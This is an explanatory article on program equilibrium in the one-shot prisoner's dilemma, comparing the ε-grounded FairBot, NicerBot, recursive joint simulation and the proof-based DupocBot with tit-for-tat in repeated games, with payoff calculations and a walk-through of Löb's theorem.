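### The correspondence with tit-for-tat

Oesterheld argued that the FairBot resembles tit-for-tat because both "start" by cooperating and then copy the opponent's behaviour from "the last round". The FairBot's deepest simulation corresponds to the opening round, and the real game corresponds to the final round.

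The resemblance extends to the payoffs. Suppose a repeated game continues after each round with probability δ. It ends after exactly t rounds with probability (1 − δ)δᵗ⁻¹, which is also round t's weight in the discounted average. The discounted average payoff therefore equals the expected payoff in the last round. In the one-shot game, only the last round yields a payoff, and 1 − ε corresponds to δ.

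A constant defector averages 3 − 2δ against tit-for-tat. Replacing δ with 1 − ε gives 1 + 2ε, the defector's payoff against the FairBot. The condition δ ≥ 1/2 likewise becomes ε ≤ 1/2.

The exploiter that alternates between defection and cooperation also has a counterpart, a contrarian program that runs the FairBot and does the opposite. If the contrarian cooperates with probability c, then c = 1 − [ε + (1 − ε)c], so c = (1 − ε)/(2 − ε). The payoff formula then gives 3/(2 − ε), the same as the alternator's 3/(1 + δ). With ε at 0.05, the contrarian cooperates about 49 per cent of the time and earns 1.54, well below the 2 it could earn by cooperating. Making the depth random gives a matcher and a contrarian a definite probability of each outcome, instead of an answer that keeps changing as the depth increases.

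### Turning other strategies into programs

Oesterheld generalised the FairBot to other strategies and other two-player games. The construction starts from any repeated-game strategy that consists of an opening move and a rule for responding to the opponent's last move.

```
def GroundedBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return opening_move
    otherwise:
        return response(opponent(GroundedBot))
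```

Cooper and colleagues call the general program the ε-grounded πBot, where π is the response rule. If π is tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and then copies each of the other player's moves, the program is FairBot.

Oesterheld proved that such programs inherit properties of the strategies they come from, and so draw the same responses from an opponent. In Filan's interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, he gave the example of exploitability, which is how much more the other player can earn than the player using the strategy. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability c, the FairBot earns 1 − ε + c(1 + ε), which is 3ε(1 − c) less than the opponent earns. The gap is largest against a constant defector, at 3ε, or 0.15 when ε is 0.05. Tit-for-tat loses to a constant defector by 3 points in the first round and ties every later round, so its average shortfall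 is 3(1 − δ), the same amount.

The construction carries over a repeated-game strategy's weaknesses as well as its strengths. For example, a forgiving version of tit-for-tat responds to a defection by cooperating 10 per cent of the time. The corresponding program, with ε at 0.05, cooperates with a constant defector with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145. The defector earns 1.29 and the program 0.855, a gap of 0.435. The repeated strategy does just as badly when δ is 0.95. Cooperating is still the best reply to the forgiving program, because a defection is still likely enough to be met with defection.

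This method does not suit strategies that need more information. Win-stay, lose-switch repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so it must know what both players did. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever, so it needs the whole history. A program could run more simulations to gather this information, but then it might never halt. Cooper and colleagues later avoided this problem by coordinating when the simulations stop.

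### Consulting an oracle instead

A reflective oracle is a theoretical device that removes the need to run the opponent. A program can ask it whether another program cooperates with probability greater than some number p, even if the other program also consults the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly when the probability is above or below p, but it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p.

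This freedom to randomise lets the oracle answer consistently where a definite yes or no would contradict itself. For example, a program might ask whether it cooperates with probability greater than 1/2 and then do the opposite of the answer. "Yes" would make it defect, and "no" would make it cooperate. If the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program cooperates with probability exactly 1/2, which is consistent with the oracle's rules.

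The oracle version of FairBot is called NicerBot. It cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. To match the opponent's probability, it can draw p at random between 0 and 1, ask the oracle whether the opponent cooperates with probability greater than p, and cooperate if the answer is "yes". If the opponent cooperates 70 per cent of the time, the answer is "yes" 70 per cent of the time.

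Two NicerBots start no chain of simulations, so they don't need ε to end one, but they still need it to guarantee mutual cooperation. Suppose first that ε is zero, and let a and b be the probabilities that the two programs cooperate. Their rules require only that a = b, so this shared probability can be one, zero, or anything in between, and the oracle can satisfy its definition by returning any of these. Filan similarly remarked in the interview that plain copying could work with a reflective oracle, depending on which oracle it was.

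With ε above zero, the rules become

a = ε + (1 − ε)b and b = ε + (1 − ε)a.

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that a = b, so a = ε + (1 − ε)a, which holds for positive ε only if a = 1. The only consistent outcome for any positive ε is therefore that both agents cooperate with certainty. Against a constant defector, NicerBot cooperates with probability ε, just as the FairBot does, and the same equilibrium proof applies.

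No computer can implement a reflective oracle, because it would have to answer questions about programs that no algorithm can answer in general. In the FairBot, ε both ends the simulation and determines which self-consistent outcome results. NicerBot is useful mainly because it separates these two roles, only the first of which takes computing time.

### The cost of simulation

A smaller ε reduces what a defector can gain but makes the chain of simulations longer. The table gives the average number of program runs for each move when two FairBots meet, and both players' payoffs when a FairBot meets a constant defector.

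| ε | Average runs per move | Defector's payoff | FairBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.002 | 0.999 |

Cutting the defector's advantage to a tenth multiplies the average running time by ten. Filan found this wasteful, since two copies with a small ε call each other many times without producing any new information. Oesterheld largely agreed, but suggested that a program could analyse the opponent's code before running it, much as a compiler looks for shortcuts. If both programs are ε-grounded, the analyser can sample the depth of the chain from its probability distribution and work out the result without making the calls. For two FairBots it can skip the sampling too, because copying cooperation any number of times yields cooperation.

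Like the copy-checking program, the shortcut depends on recognising the opponent's text, but a FairBot that doesn't recognise it runs the ordinary simulation instead, which only takes longer.

Running more than one simulation per call is a much more serious problem. Suppose that a program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise starts two simulations, each of which may start two more. Let h be the probability that the whole process eventually halts. It halts if the program cooperates outright or if both simulations halt, so

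h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

This equation has two solutions, h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues showed that when ε is below 1/2, the probability of halting never rises above the smaller one. When ε is 0.05, that probability is about 5 per cent, so the program almost never returns a move unless its first draw makes it cooperate. More generally, the process can run forever whenever each call starts more than one further call on average. This is why a FairBot cannot simply simulate two opponents in a three-player game.

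Halting with probability 1 does not guarantee a reasonable running time either. In the generalised programs that Cooper and colleagues designed, the simulations all stop at the same depth, but their number grows so fast with depth that the average running time is infinite for small ε. Most of these simulations are duplicates. If the program stores each result and looks it up when the same call recurs, the average running time becomes finite and grows only as a polynomial in 1/ε, provided the response rule is quick to compute.

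The essay *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an attempt to avoid nested simulation by cooperating only with "nice" opponents, meaning those that won't exploit a program they expect to cooperate. The quickest test for niceness is to run the opponent against an unconditional cooperator. The FairBot passes this test at once. But an opponent can see which program it is facing, so it can recognise the test, cooperate with the unconditional cooperator, and defect in the real game.

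A more careful version edits the opponent's code instead. Wherever the opponent would simulate the tester, the tester substitutes the answer "cooperate", then checks whether the edited program could still defect. This works on the FairBot, which cooperates on both branches after the edit. It fails on a copy of the tester, which inspects its opponent but never simulates it directly. There is then nothing to replace, so the two testers defect against each other. The essay offers no satisfactory rule for which other calls to replace, because a looser rule would let exploitative programs pass.

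### Opponents that never finish

An opponent can also defeat simulation by looping forever, because a FairBot that simulates it will loop too, unless the FairBot happens to cooperate outright. Oesterheld assumes either that every program halts or that a program that doesn't halt is assigned a default move, such as defection. Under the second assumption, a program that loops forever against the FairBot earns the same 1.10 as a constant defector, and the equilibrium proof still holds. However, a referee could not always apply this rule, because no general method can distinguish a program that never halts from one that is slow.

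In practice, a program can use a time limit instead, but this can make a cooperative program defect. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the example of BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to a second, copies the result if it gets one and defects if time runs out. Suppose a second is long enough for ten nested calls to the FairBot with ε at 0.05. The probability that none of the ten cooperates outright is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, and in that case BudgetBot defects. With enough time for 100 calls, the probability would fall to 0.6 per cent. A time limit therefore does little harm if it is several times longer than an average chain takes, but the two players may have written their programs without knowing each other's limit or ε.

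A commenter on the essay proposed giving each program a fixed allowance of computing steps, part of which it can pass on to the programs it simulates. This would limit the total running time, but a program that runs out of steps would still need a default move, which brings back the drawbacks of a fixed step limit.

An allowance could also undermine the equilibrium proof, which assumes that the opponent behaves the same way in the simulation as in the real game. A program that can see how much of its allowance is left can guess whether it is being simulated. It could cooperate when the allowance is small, to mislead the FairBot, and defect when the allowance is full, to collect 3 in the real game. Anything else that reveals the depth of the simulation, such as a clock, would allow the same strategy.

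Cooper and colleagues compare a player's program only with alternatives that halt. On its own, this rule would allow a kind of blackmail. A program could simulate its opponent, defect if the opponent cooperates, and loop forever if the opponent defects. Only a program that always cooperates is sure to halt against it, so always cooperating counts as a best reply even though it earns 0, less than the 1 that a player can secure by defecting in the original game. To rule out such threats in their general analysis of simulation-based programs, Cooper and colleagues require that the programs still halt if one player switches to any other program that halts wherever the old one did, whatever moves the new program makes. Their ε-grounded programs meet this requirement.

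## What one-shot prediction shares with repeated play and where they differ

If δ equals 1 − ε, a constant defector earns the same average payoff against the ε-grounded FairBot as against tit-for-tat. One explanation is that predicting an opponent serves as a previous round of play against them.

### Logical time

The broadest version of this idea relies on logical time, in which one event comes after another if it depends on how the other turns out. Suppose a chess player considers moving a bishop, works out that this would lead to a loss, and leaves the bishop where it is. The losing game is never played, but the player's real move depends on it and therefore comes later in logical time. Strategic time also follows the flow of information, but logical time counts hypothetical games as events too.

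On this view, all games are repeated games. A player forecasts the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma by looking at similar problems small enough to work out, including the same dilemma between players who have had less time to think. These smaller problems act as earlier rounds. A player who cooperates because the opponent cooperates in these problems is playing tit-for-tat in a game that is played only once.

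Logical time is an informal aid to intuition, and it doesn't determine which smaller problems count as earlier rounds. Two players can reciprocate across imagined rounds only if they imagine compatible rounds. Even then, repeated games have many equilibria, and imagining more rounds doesn't help the players choose between them.

Learning to predict an opponent also doesn't make a player reciprocate. With logical induction, a program gradually learns to assign good probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about what other programs will do. Agents that use it can predict each other well by studying how similar agents behave in similar situations. But if each agent considers only its payoff from the present decision, they end up playing roughly a correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a signal, such as a traffic light, and has no reason to depart from the behaviour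 it recommends. As Kovarik and colleagues note, the only correlated equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. These agents therefore do worse, even on the present decision, than agents that treat it as one round of a longer game.

### Simulating the game once

Kovarik and colleagues test the analogy in a setting with exact rules. Two players each delegate their choice to an agent, which can be any decision-making program. A device simulates the two agents playing the prisoner's dilemma, and both agents watch this simulation before they choose. Two FairBots, by contrast, each run their own simulation.

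Suppose first that the device runs one simulation and the simulated agents have no device. An agent that has watched a simulation then knows it is in the real game, because simulated agents have nothing to watch. Its opponent can't respond to its move, so it defects whatever the simulation showed. The simulated agents' moves therefore have no effect on the real agents' moves, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

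One-shot prediction is like a two-round prisoner's dilemma in which only the second round counts toward the payoffs. Both players know when they have reached the last round, so cooperation breaks down as it does in a game of exactly ten rounds.

### Simulations within simulations

In recursive joint simulation, the simulated agents have a device too, as do the agents in the simulation that they watch, and so on. To stop the chain from running forever, each device has a small chance, say 1 per cent, of refusing to start a simulation. The game then proceeds as follows:

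1. The real game's device starts a simulation, that simulation's device starts another, and so on until a device refuses.
2. The agents at the deepest level have nothing to watch, and they choose first.
3. The agents one level up see those moves and then choose. At every level, the agents see the moves from all the levels below.
4. The real agents choose last, and only their moves determine the payoffs.

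```
def play(agent1, agent2):
    with probability 0.01:
        history = []
    otherwise:
        history = play(agent1, agent2)
    moves = (agent1(history), agent2(history))
    return history + [moves]
```

The last pair of moves in the list is the real one. The agents at each level see how many simulations are below them, but not how many levels are above.

Suppose both agents use grim trigger, so each cooperates unless it has watched a simulation in which the other defected. An agent that has watched five simulations in which everyone cooperated has a 99 per cent chance of being in a simulation itself and a 1 per cent chance of being in the real game. These chances would be the same if it had watched fifty, because whether one device runs a simulation doesn't depend on whether the others do.

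If it is in the real game, defecting earns 3 instead of 2. If it is in a simulation, the opponent will see the defection and defect at every higher level. The agent can then do no better than defect in the real game too, which pays 1 instead of 2. Defecting therefore earns

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02

on average, while cooperating earns 2. If the device runs each simulation with probability p, defecting earns 3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p. This is what a constant defector averages against tit-for-tat when δ = p, and again cooperation is at least as good once p reaches 1/2.

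The simulated agent has a reason to cooperate even if it cares about nothing inside the simulation, because the real opponent will see its move and respond to it. Kovarik and colleagues contrast this with Adam Elga's story of Dr Evil (2004), in which the threat is to torture simulated copies of him. That threat would not influence an agent that cares only about the real world. They also distinguish their mechanism from the argument that similar players should cooperate because they will choose alike. In recursive simulation, the opponent observes the agent's move, so the case for cooperating does not depend on disputed views about decision theory.

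Under grim trigger, as under tit-for-tat, an agent that sees its opponent defect once may do better to forgive than to retaliate, because the opponent will keep cooperating until it sees a defection. A stricter version of grim trigger, in which a defection by either agent makes both defect from then on, removes this incentive to forgive because forgiving would not restore cooperation.

### Why this is equivalent to a repeated game

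| Repeated game | Recursive joint simulation |
|---|---|
| First round | Deepest level |
| Last round | Real game |
| Moves in earlier rounds | Moves in the simulations an agent has watched |
| Chance that the game continues | Chance that a device runs another simulation |

Kovarik and colleagues prove the equivalence in two steps. Both use an intermediate repeated game in which only the last round determines the payoffs, and players don't know whether the round they are playing is the last.

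The first step shows that recursive simulation and the intermediate game produce the same results. The intermediate game continues after each round with probability p, so it lasts exactly k rounds with probability pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p). This is also the probability that the real game has exactly k − 1 simulations below it. In both cases, the players respond to a list of earlier moves, and the final moves determine the payoffs. So for any given strategies, each sequence of moves has the same probability in both.

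The second step is to compare the intermediate game with an ordinary repeated game whose discount factor is p. As in the comparison of the FairBot with tit-for-tat, each round's weight in the discounted average equals its chance of being the last, so every combination of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both games.

The spread of payoffs can still differ. When p is 0.95, a constant defector facing tit-for-tat in the ordinary game gets a discounted average payoff of exactly 1.10. In the intermediate game, the defector gets 3 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, which also averages 1.10. Equilibria depend only on expected payoffs, so the two games have the same equilibria, and the folk theorem carries over to recursive simulation. The proof works for any number of players.

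The probability of another simulation can change along the chain. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a person who must pull a lever to start each simulation and eventually runs out of patience. This is equivalent to a repeated game whose rounds have different weights, as long as the chain is certain to end.

A fixed limit on the number of simulations is a bigger problem for cooperation. Suppose a device runs each of the first three with probability 0.8 but never runs a fourth. This is equivalent to a repeated game with four rounds, whose weights are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. Agents that have watched three simulations know they are in the real game, so they defect. Agents at the level below expect this and defect too, and the same reasoning applies at each level down to the deepest. A known last round rules out better outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma, though not in some other games.

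### Whether an agent can tell where it is

The argument for cooperating used the probability that an agent is in the real game. Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities to one's own location, especially when someone may face the same situation more than once without remembering it. That problem does not arise here when an agent chooses its move, because by then it knows how many simulations lie below it, and only one level in any run has that number.

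Most of the proposed methods therefore agree on the probabilities. Kovarik and colleagues mention one exception, generalised single halfing, but it also gives odd answers in ordinary repeated games. If a fair coin determines whether a game lasts one round or two, a player using this method in the first round would put the chance of a second round at only 1/3.

A more practical worry is that an agent might detect the simulation, cooperate in every simulation, and defect in the real game. Cooperation would then fail, as it does with a single simulation. Kovarik and colleagues consider whether an agent could always tell the difference in principle, perhaps because a simulated mind would lack real consciousness. They reply that a program receives its surroundings as bits, and a simulation can supply the same bits. They add that people already test many simple programs in ways the programs cannot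 distinguish from real use.

Whether a simulation can pass for the real interaction depends in practice on how much the agent interacts with the world. In one example from Kovarik and colleagues, Alice and Bob each want to give more to a charity if the other does. Each submits a program to a trusted third party, Cecile, who runs the recursive simulation on her computer and donates the amounts that the top-level programs return. The programs receive only a list of earlier results, so if the computer is secure, they can't tell which run is real. If the programs had to make the donations from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would need to build convincing copies of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues think the difficulty probably rises sharply with the amount of interaction, and they leave the problem open.

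### Programs that share random numbers

Recursive joint simulation needs someone like Cecile to run the device. Cooper and colleagues showed that programs can produce much the same result themselves if they all receive the same sequence of random numbers. Each program works as follows:

1. It counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. This is how many earlier rounds it will simulate.
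2. If the count is zero, it plays its opening move.
3. Otherwise, it runs every player's program, including its own, on shortened copies of the sequence. Removing the first number gives the previous round, removing two gives the round before that, and so on.
4. It applies its strategy to the resulting history.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.03. The count is two, so there are two earlier rounds. Removing one number leaves a count of one, and removing two leaves a count of zero. All programs that follow this scheme with the same ε stop at the same depth and construct the same history, so simulating several opponents no longer makes the process run forever.

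The history also lets a program use grim trigger or win-stay, lose-switch, which the ε-grounded FairBot can't do with its single simulation. With three players, the history can show who defected first. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 points or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can punish either of them by transferring 3 points from that player to the other. If player 2 defects, it gains 5 points. Player 3 can respond by defecting, but that costs player 2 only 3 points, so player 1 must also take 3 points from player 2 to make defection unprofitable. But if player 1 sees only that player 3 defected, it can't tell whether player 3 defected first or was punishing player 2.

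Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem for any number of players whose programs share random numbers. If ε is small enough, programs of this type can sustain in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on that player.

The programs must coordinate closely to get this result. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld said that programs with slightly different values of ε still halt but no longer correspond neatly to players in a repeated game. The programs must also punish a player for basing a move on private random numbers, because such a move could differ between the simulation and the real game. Oesterheld acknowledged that a player might use private randomness for an innocent reason, such as choosing a password.

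### Programs that draw their own random numbers

If the programs do not share random numbers, each must simulate the others using its own. Oesterheld described the resulting history as "complete fiction". Suppose you and I want to deter Alice from defecting. In my simulation, Alice defects and we both punish her, while in yours everyone cooperates. In the real game, I punish Alice and you cooperate, which happened in neither simulation.

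Separate draws can make occasional defection profitable even with two players. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second. Money sent doubles to $6, and the second player can keep it all or return $4. Suppose the first player simulates the second player's program once and sends the money only if the simulated program returns $4. If the second player's program is greedy with probability q, its average payoff is

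(1 − q)(2 + 4q) = 2 + 2q − 4q².

This reaches $2.25 when q is 1/4, compared with $2 for a program that always returns the money. Occasional greed earns more because the program may be fair in the simulation and greedy in the real game. In repeated play, the first player would respond to what the second player had actually done.

If the first player runs the second player's program twice and sends the money only if both runs are fair, this advantage disappears. The average payoff becomes 2 − 6q² + 4q³, which is below 2 for every positive q. The first player can safely run two simulations here because the second player's program returns the money without simulating anyone. If both programs ran two simulations whenever they were called, they might never halt.

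Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, found a related limit on one-sided simulation. If the simulator can learn the other player's probabilities but not the outcome of the random draw, simulation does not help in any game where the other player's action can depend on the simulator's.

With three players, more simulations are not always enough to sustain cooperation. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates who get 10 pieces of gold each if they all cooperate. Pirate 1 can get 14 by defecting. But if the other two both hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. With shared random numbers, the other two can hire lawyers in response to the same simulated defection, which makes defection unprofitable.

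Without shared numbers, pirate 1 can submit a program that defects with probability 3/4 and uses a single draw to fix its move in every round of the simulated history. Each of the other programs then sees a defection with probability 3/4, but independently of the other and of what pirate 1 really does. They both hire lawyers in only 9/16 of games, and pirate 1 averages

(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × (0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 10) = 10.75.

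If the others punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues proved that no simulation-based programs can keep all three pirates cooperating without shared randomness, as long as the programs meet the earlier requirement that nobody can threaten to run forever.

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 avoids this problem, because the other player's cooperation always raises your payoff by 2 and yours always lowers it by 1. Average payoffs therefore depend only on how often each player cooperates, not on whether they do so at the same time. Cooper and colleagues proved that, in all games whose payoffs add up in this way, their programs satisfy a folk theorem without shared randomness.

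With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, alternating against tit-for-tat and the corresponding strategy in one-shot prediction give different averages. If δ is close to 1, an opponent that alternates against tit-for-tat gets 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5. The corresponding program does the opposite of what it predicts the FairBot will do. If ε is very small, the two programs' separate draws make all four outcomes about equally likely, so the program averages (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both averages are 1.5.

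### What carries over

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, one-shot prediction and repeated play have the same threshold for cooperation. Tit-for-tat, the ε-grounded FairBot, and grim trigger under recursive simulation all sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round, or of another level of simulation, is at least 1/2.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so being able to predict an opponent makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

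Unfair equilibria carry over too. Kovarik and colleagues describe an agent that insists on defecting against a cooperating opponent whenever the number of simulations below it is divisible by ten, and threatens to defect forever if the opponent refuses. If p is close to 1, this agent averages about 2.1 and its opponent about 1.8. The opponent accepts because refusing would leave it with about 1. In a repeated game, the opponent's losses would be spread over many rounds, but in the one-shot game it has a 10 per cent chance of getting 0 and no later round to make up for it.

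Oesterheld told Filan that he had "very mixed feelings" about folk theorems because they allow so many bad outcomes. Kovarik and colleagues are more optimistic because they think players will use joint simulation only if each expects to do better than in the original game. That would rule out agreements that leave someone worse off, but not ones that give most of the gain to one side.

Mistakes echo in both settings. Suppose each player misreads an observed move with probability 0.01, and let x be the probability that a FairBot cooperates with its copy. It cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it observes cooperation with probability 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x), or 0.01 + 0.98x. Therefore

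x = ε + (1 − ε)(0.01 + 0.98x).

When ε is 0.05, this becomes x = 0.0595 + 0.931x, so x is about 0.86. Misreading 1 per cent of moves reduces cooperation from 100 to about 86 per cent, because each program copies the errors made in the simulations below it.

Two tit-for-tat players with δ = 0.95 have the same average chance of cooperation. They cooperate in the first round, which has a weight of 0.05 in the average. In each later round, the chance of cooperation is 0.01 plus 0.98 times the chance in the previous round, which gives the same equation for x. The chance falls to about 83 per cent after 20 rounds and 57 per cent after 100, and approaches 50 per cent.

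Forgiving some defections raises cooperation in both settings. If a player forgives 10 per cent of the defections it observes, the equation becomes x = 0.05 + 0.95(0.109 + 0.882x), and cooperation reaches about 95 per cent.

### What does not carry over

Players in a repeated game score points in every round, so someone who defects in the first round keeps the 3 points whatever happens later. In a one-shot game, players score only once, in the real game. A defection in a simulation earns no points directly and matters only through its effect on the real game. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld described the programs with shared randomness as playing a mental repeated game in which chance selects the real round.

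The earlier rounds are also hypothetical. In ordinary repeated play, both players have experienced the same moves, even if one of them misread some. Two predictors may disagree about the whole history unless they share a simulation or its random numbers. But a simulated defection harms nobody. A tit-for-tat player has to risk cooperating with a defector to learn how the other player behaves, while a predictor can learn this before making its only real move.

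Tit-for-tat needs to see only its opponent's previous move, so it can play against a stranger whose reasoning is completely hidden. Logical tit-for-tat has no past moves to observe, so a program that follows it needs to be able to read the opponent's source code or run it. This access can reveal how the opponent would act in situations that have never arisen.

Repeated play also gives a player more chances to experiment. Oesterheld gave the example of a tit-for-tat player that defects in round 20 to see whether its opponent responds. A program in a one-shot game makes only one real move, so it cannot compare the opponent's responses to cooperation and defection in the same way. It could run the opponent against a different program, but the opponent can read the program it faces and may behave differently.

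The largest difference is what deters defection. In repeated play, a player who defects today may lose points in later rounds. A one-shot game has no later rounds, so the deterrent has to come from a link between the two players' moves. In a program game, submitting a program that defects changes the result the opponent's program gets when simulating it. In recursive joint simulation, an agent might be in a simulation that its real opponent is watching. An agent that knew it was in the real game would gain a point by defecting, with no future loss to offset it.

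## Ending the regress by proof

A program can try to prove what its opponent will do instead of running the opponent. The proof-based FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

```
def DupocBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(DupocBot) == cooperate:
        return cooperate
    else:
        return defect
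```

The name DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", distinguishes this program from the ε-grounded FairBot. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues published it in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) and credited Vladimir Slepnev with discovering that two copies cooperate with each other.

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. DupocBot uses the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), which describe the whole numbers. These axioms can also settle questions about programs, because every program can be encoded as a number, which turns "this program cooperates" into a statement of arithmetic. Checking a proof is mechanical, so a program can search for one by checking strings of characters in turn. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, point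 out that the two programs can even be in different programming languages.

A short proof shows that an unconditional cooperator will cooperate, so DupocBot cooperates with it. If the axioms prove only true statements, no proof shows that a constant defector will cooperate, so DupocBot defects against it. The outcome is much less obvious when DupocBot meets a copy of itself.

### Why two copies seem bound to defect

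Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Proving that the other copy cooperates seems to require proving that it finds a proof, which would require proving that the first copy finds a proof, and so on. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) notes that no proof of limited length could contain this endless chain, so one might expect both searches to fail and both copies to defect.

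Mutual defection also looks self-consistent, because if neither proof exists, neither program finds one and both defect as instructed. But whether a proof exists has a definite answer in arithmetic, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection can't both be the outcome.

### Löb's theorem

Let □P stand for the statement "P has a proof", which is itself a statement of arithmetic, and let ⊢ P mean that PA proves P. Löb's theorem says:

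if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

In words, if the system can prove that P is true if provable, then it can prove P.

Löb's theorem shows that a consistent system can't prove □P → P for every P, even though whatever it proves should be true. Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □P → P is equivalent to 0 = 1 having no proof, which means that the system is consistent. If the system could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents Gödel's theorem as this special case of Löb's.

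The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P". Gödel's techniques for self-reference guarantee that such a sentence exists. Assuming that the system proves □P → P, it can also prove each of the following lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → P), by the choice of L.
2. □L → (□□L → □P), because a proof of L gives a proof of □L → P, which combines with a proof of □L to give a proof of P.
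3. □L → □□L, because the system can check any proof of L and so prove that L has one.
4. □L → □P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □L → P, from line 4 and the assumption □P → P.
6. L, from lines 1 and 5.
7. □L, because line 6 completes a proof of L.
8. P, from lines 5 and 7.

The argument never goes deeper than a proof about a proof. Statements that refer to themselves replace the endless chain.

Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955 to answer the logician Leon Henkin's question of whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. It is, because such a sentence satisfies □P → P by construction. Two copies of DupocBot are like Henkin's sentence rather than Gaifman's Truth Teller, because each cooperates if and only if its cooperation has a proof.

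### Cooperation line by line

The same result holds for two versions of DupocBot with different texts. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The programs' instructions give

A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

PA can prove both equivalences from the programs' texts. Barasz and colleagues then derive cooperation as follows:

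1. □B → A and □A → B, from the equivalences.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by combining the two parts of line 1, where ∧ means "and".
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof that both programs cooperate yields a proof about each one.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate. Each program's search finds the proof about the other, so both cooperate and each player gets 2.

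This derivation uses only half of each equivalence, namely that a program cooperates if it finds a proof. The other half, that it cooperates only if it finds one, protects it from exploitation. If DupocBot's proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then DupocBot cooperates only when its opponent does, so it never gets the sucker's payoff of 0.

Two copies of DupocBot are also in equilibrium. If an opponent defects against DupocBot, DupocBot defects too, and the opponent gets 1. An opponent that cooperates gets at most 2, which is what a copy gets. Against a constant defector, DupocBot gets 1, the same as it would get by always defecting and slightly more than the ε-grounded FairBot gets.

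The two programs can cooperate even if they use different axioms. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one program adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other adds the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but every proof in PA is also valid in both, including the proof of mutual cooperation.

A program with false axioms can still be exploited, because the protection against exploitation depends on soundness. Suppose an opponent cooperates if and only if PA proves 0 = 1. Assuming PA is consistent, this opponent will defect. But a program with the axiom that PA is inconsistent can prove that the opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets a payoff of 0.

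### The direction of the search

CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") reverses DupocBot's instructions. It searches for a proof that its opponent will defect and cooperates unless it finds one. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default. If P is the statement that both copies defect, then a proof of P would make both of them defect. So □P → P again holds, and Löb's theorem gives P.

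Oesterheld explained this in Filan's interview by replacing the moves with two neutral labels, A and B. A program that outputs A if it can prove that its opponent outputs A, and otherwise outputs B, outputs A against a copy of itself. The logic is the same whether A means cooperation or defection. Filan compared the proof search to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy, so the programmer should choose a good one.

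Tit-for-tat depends on its opening move in a similar way. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate because the strategy is defined to open with cooperation. If both opened with defection, they would defect in every round. The ε-grounded FairBot also has a stipulated first move, at the bottom of its chain of simulations. DupocBot has no stipulated first move, and it defects if it finds no proof. Its programmer favours cooperation by choosing which statement it tries to prove.

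An agent that relies on proof therefore still needs a starting preference between the two self-consistent outcomes. But DupocBot, unlike tit-for-tat, doesn't risk acting on that preference too early, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate.

### Proofs of limited length

No algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. If no proof exists, an unlimited search runs forever and DupocBot never reaches the instruction to defect. A usable version has to stop after checking every string of up to k characters, but it might then miss a proof of mutual cooperation that is longer than k.

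Critch (2016) showed that cooperation survives this change, by proving a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs. Let □ₖP mean that P has a proof of at most k characters, and let P[k] be the statement that two copies of DupocBot with limit k cooperate. The theorem has the following form:

if the system proves that □ₖP[k] → P[k] for every sufficiently large k, then P[k] has a proof of at most k characters for every sufficiently large k.

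The condition holds because two copies with limit k cooperate if such a proof exists. So once k passes some threshold, the proof exists and both copies find it. The theorem does not give the threshold's value.

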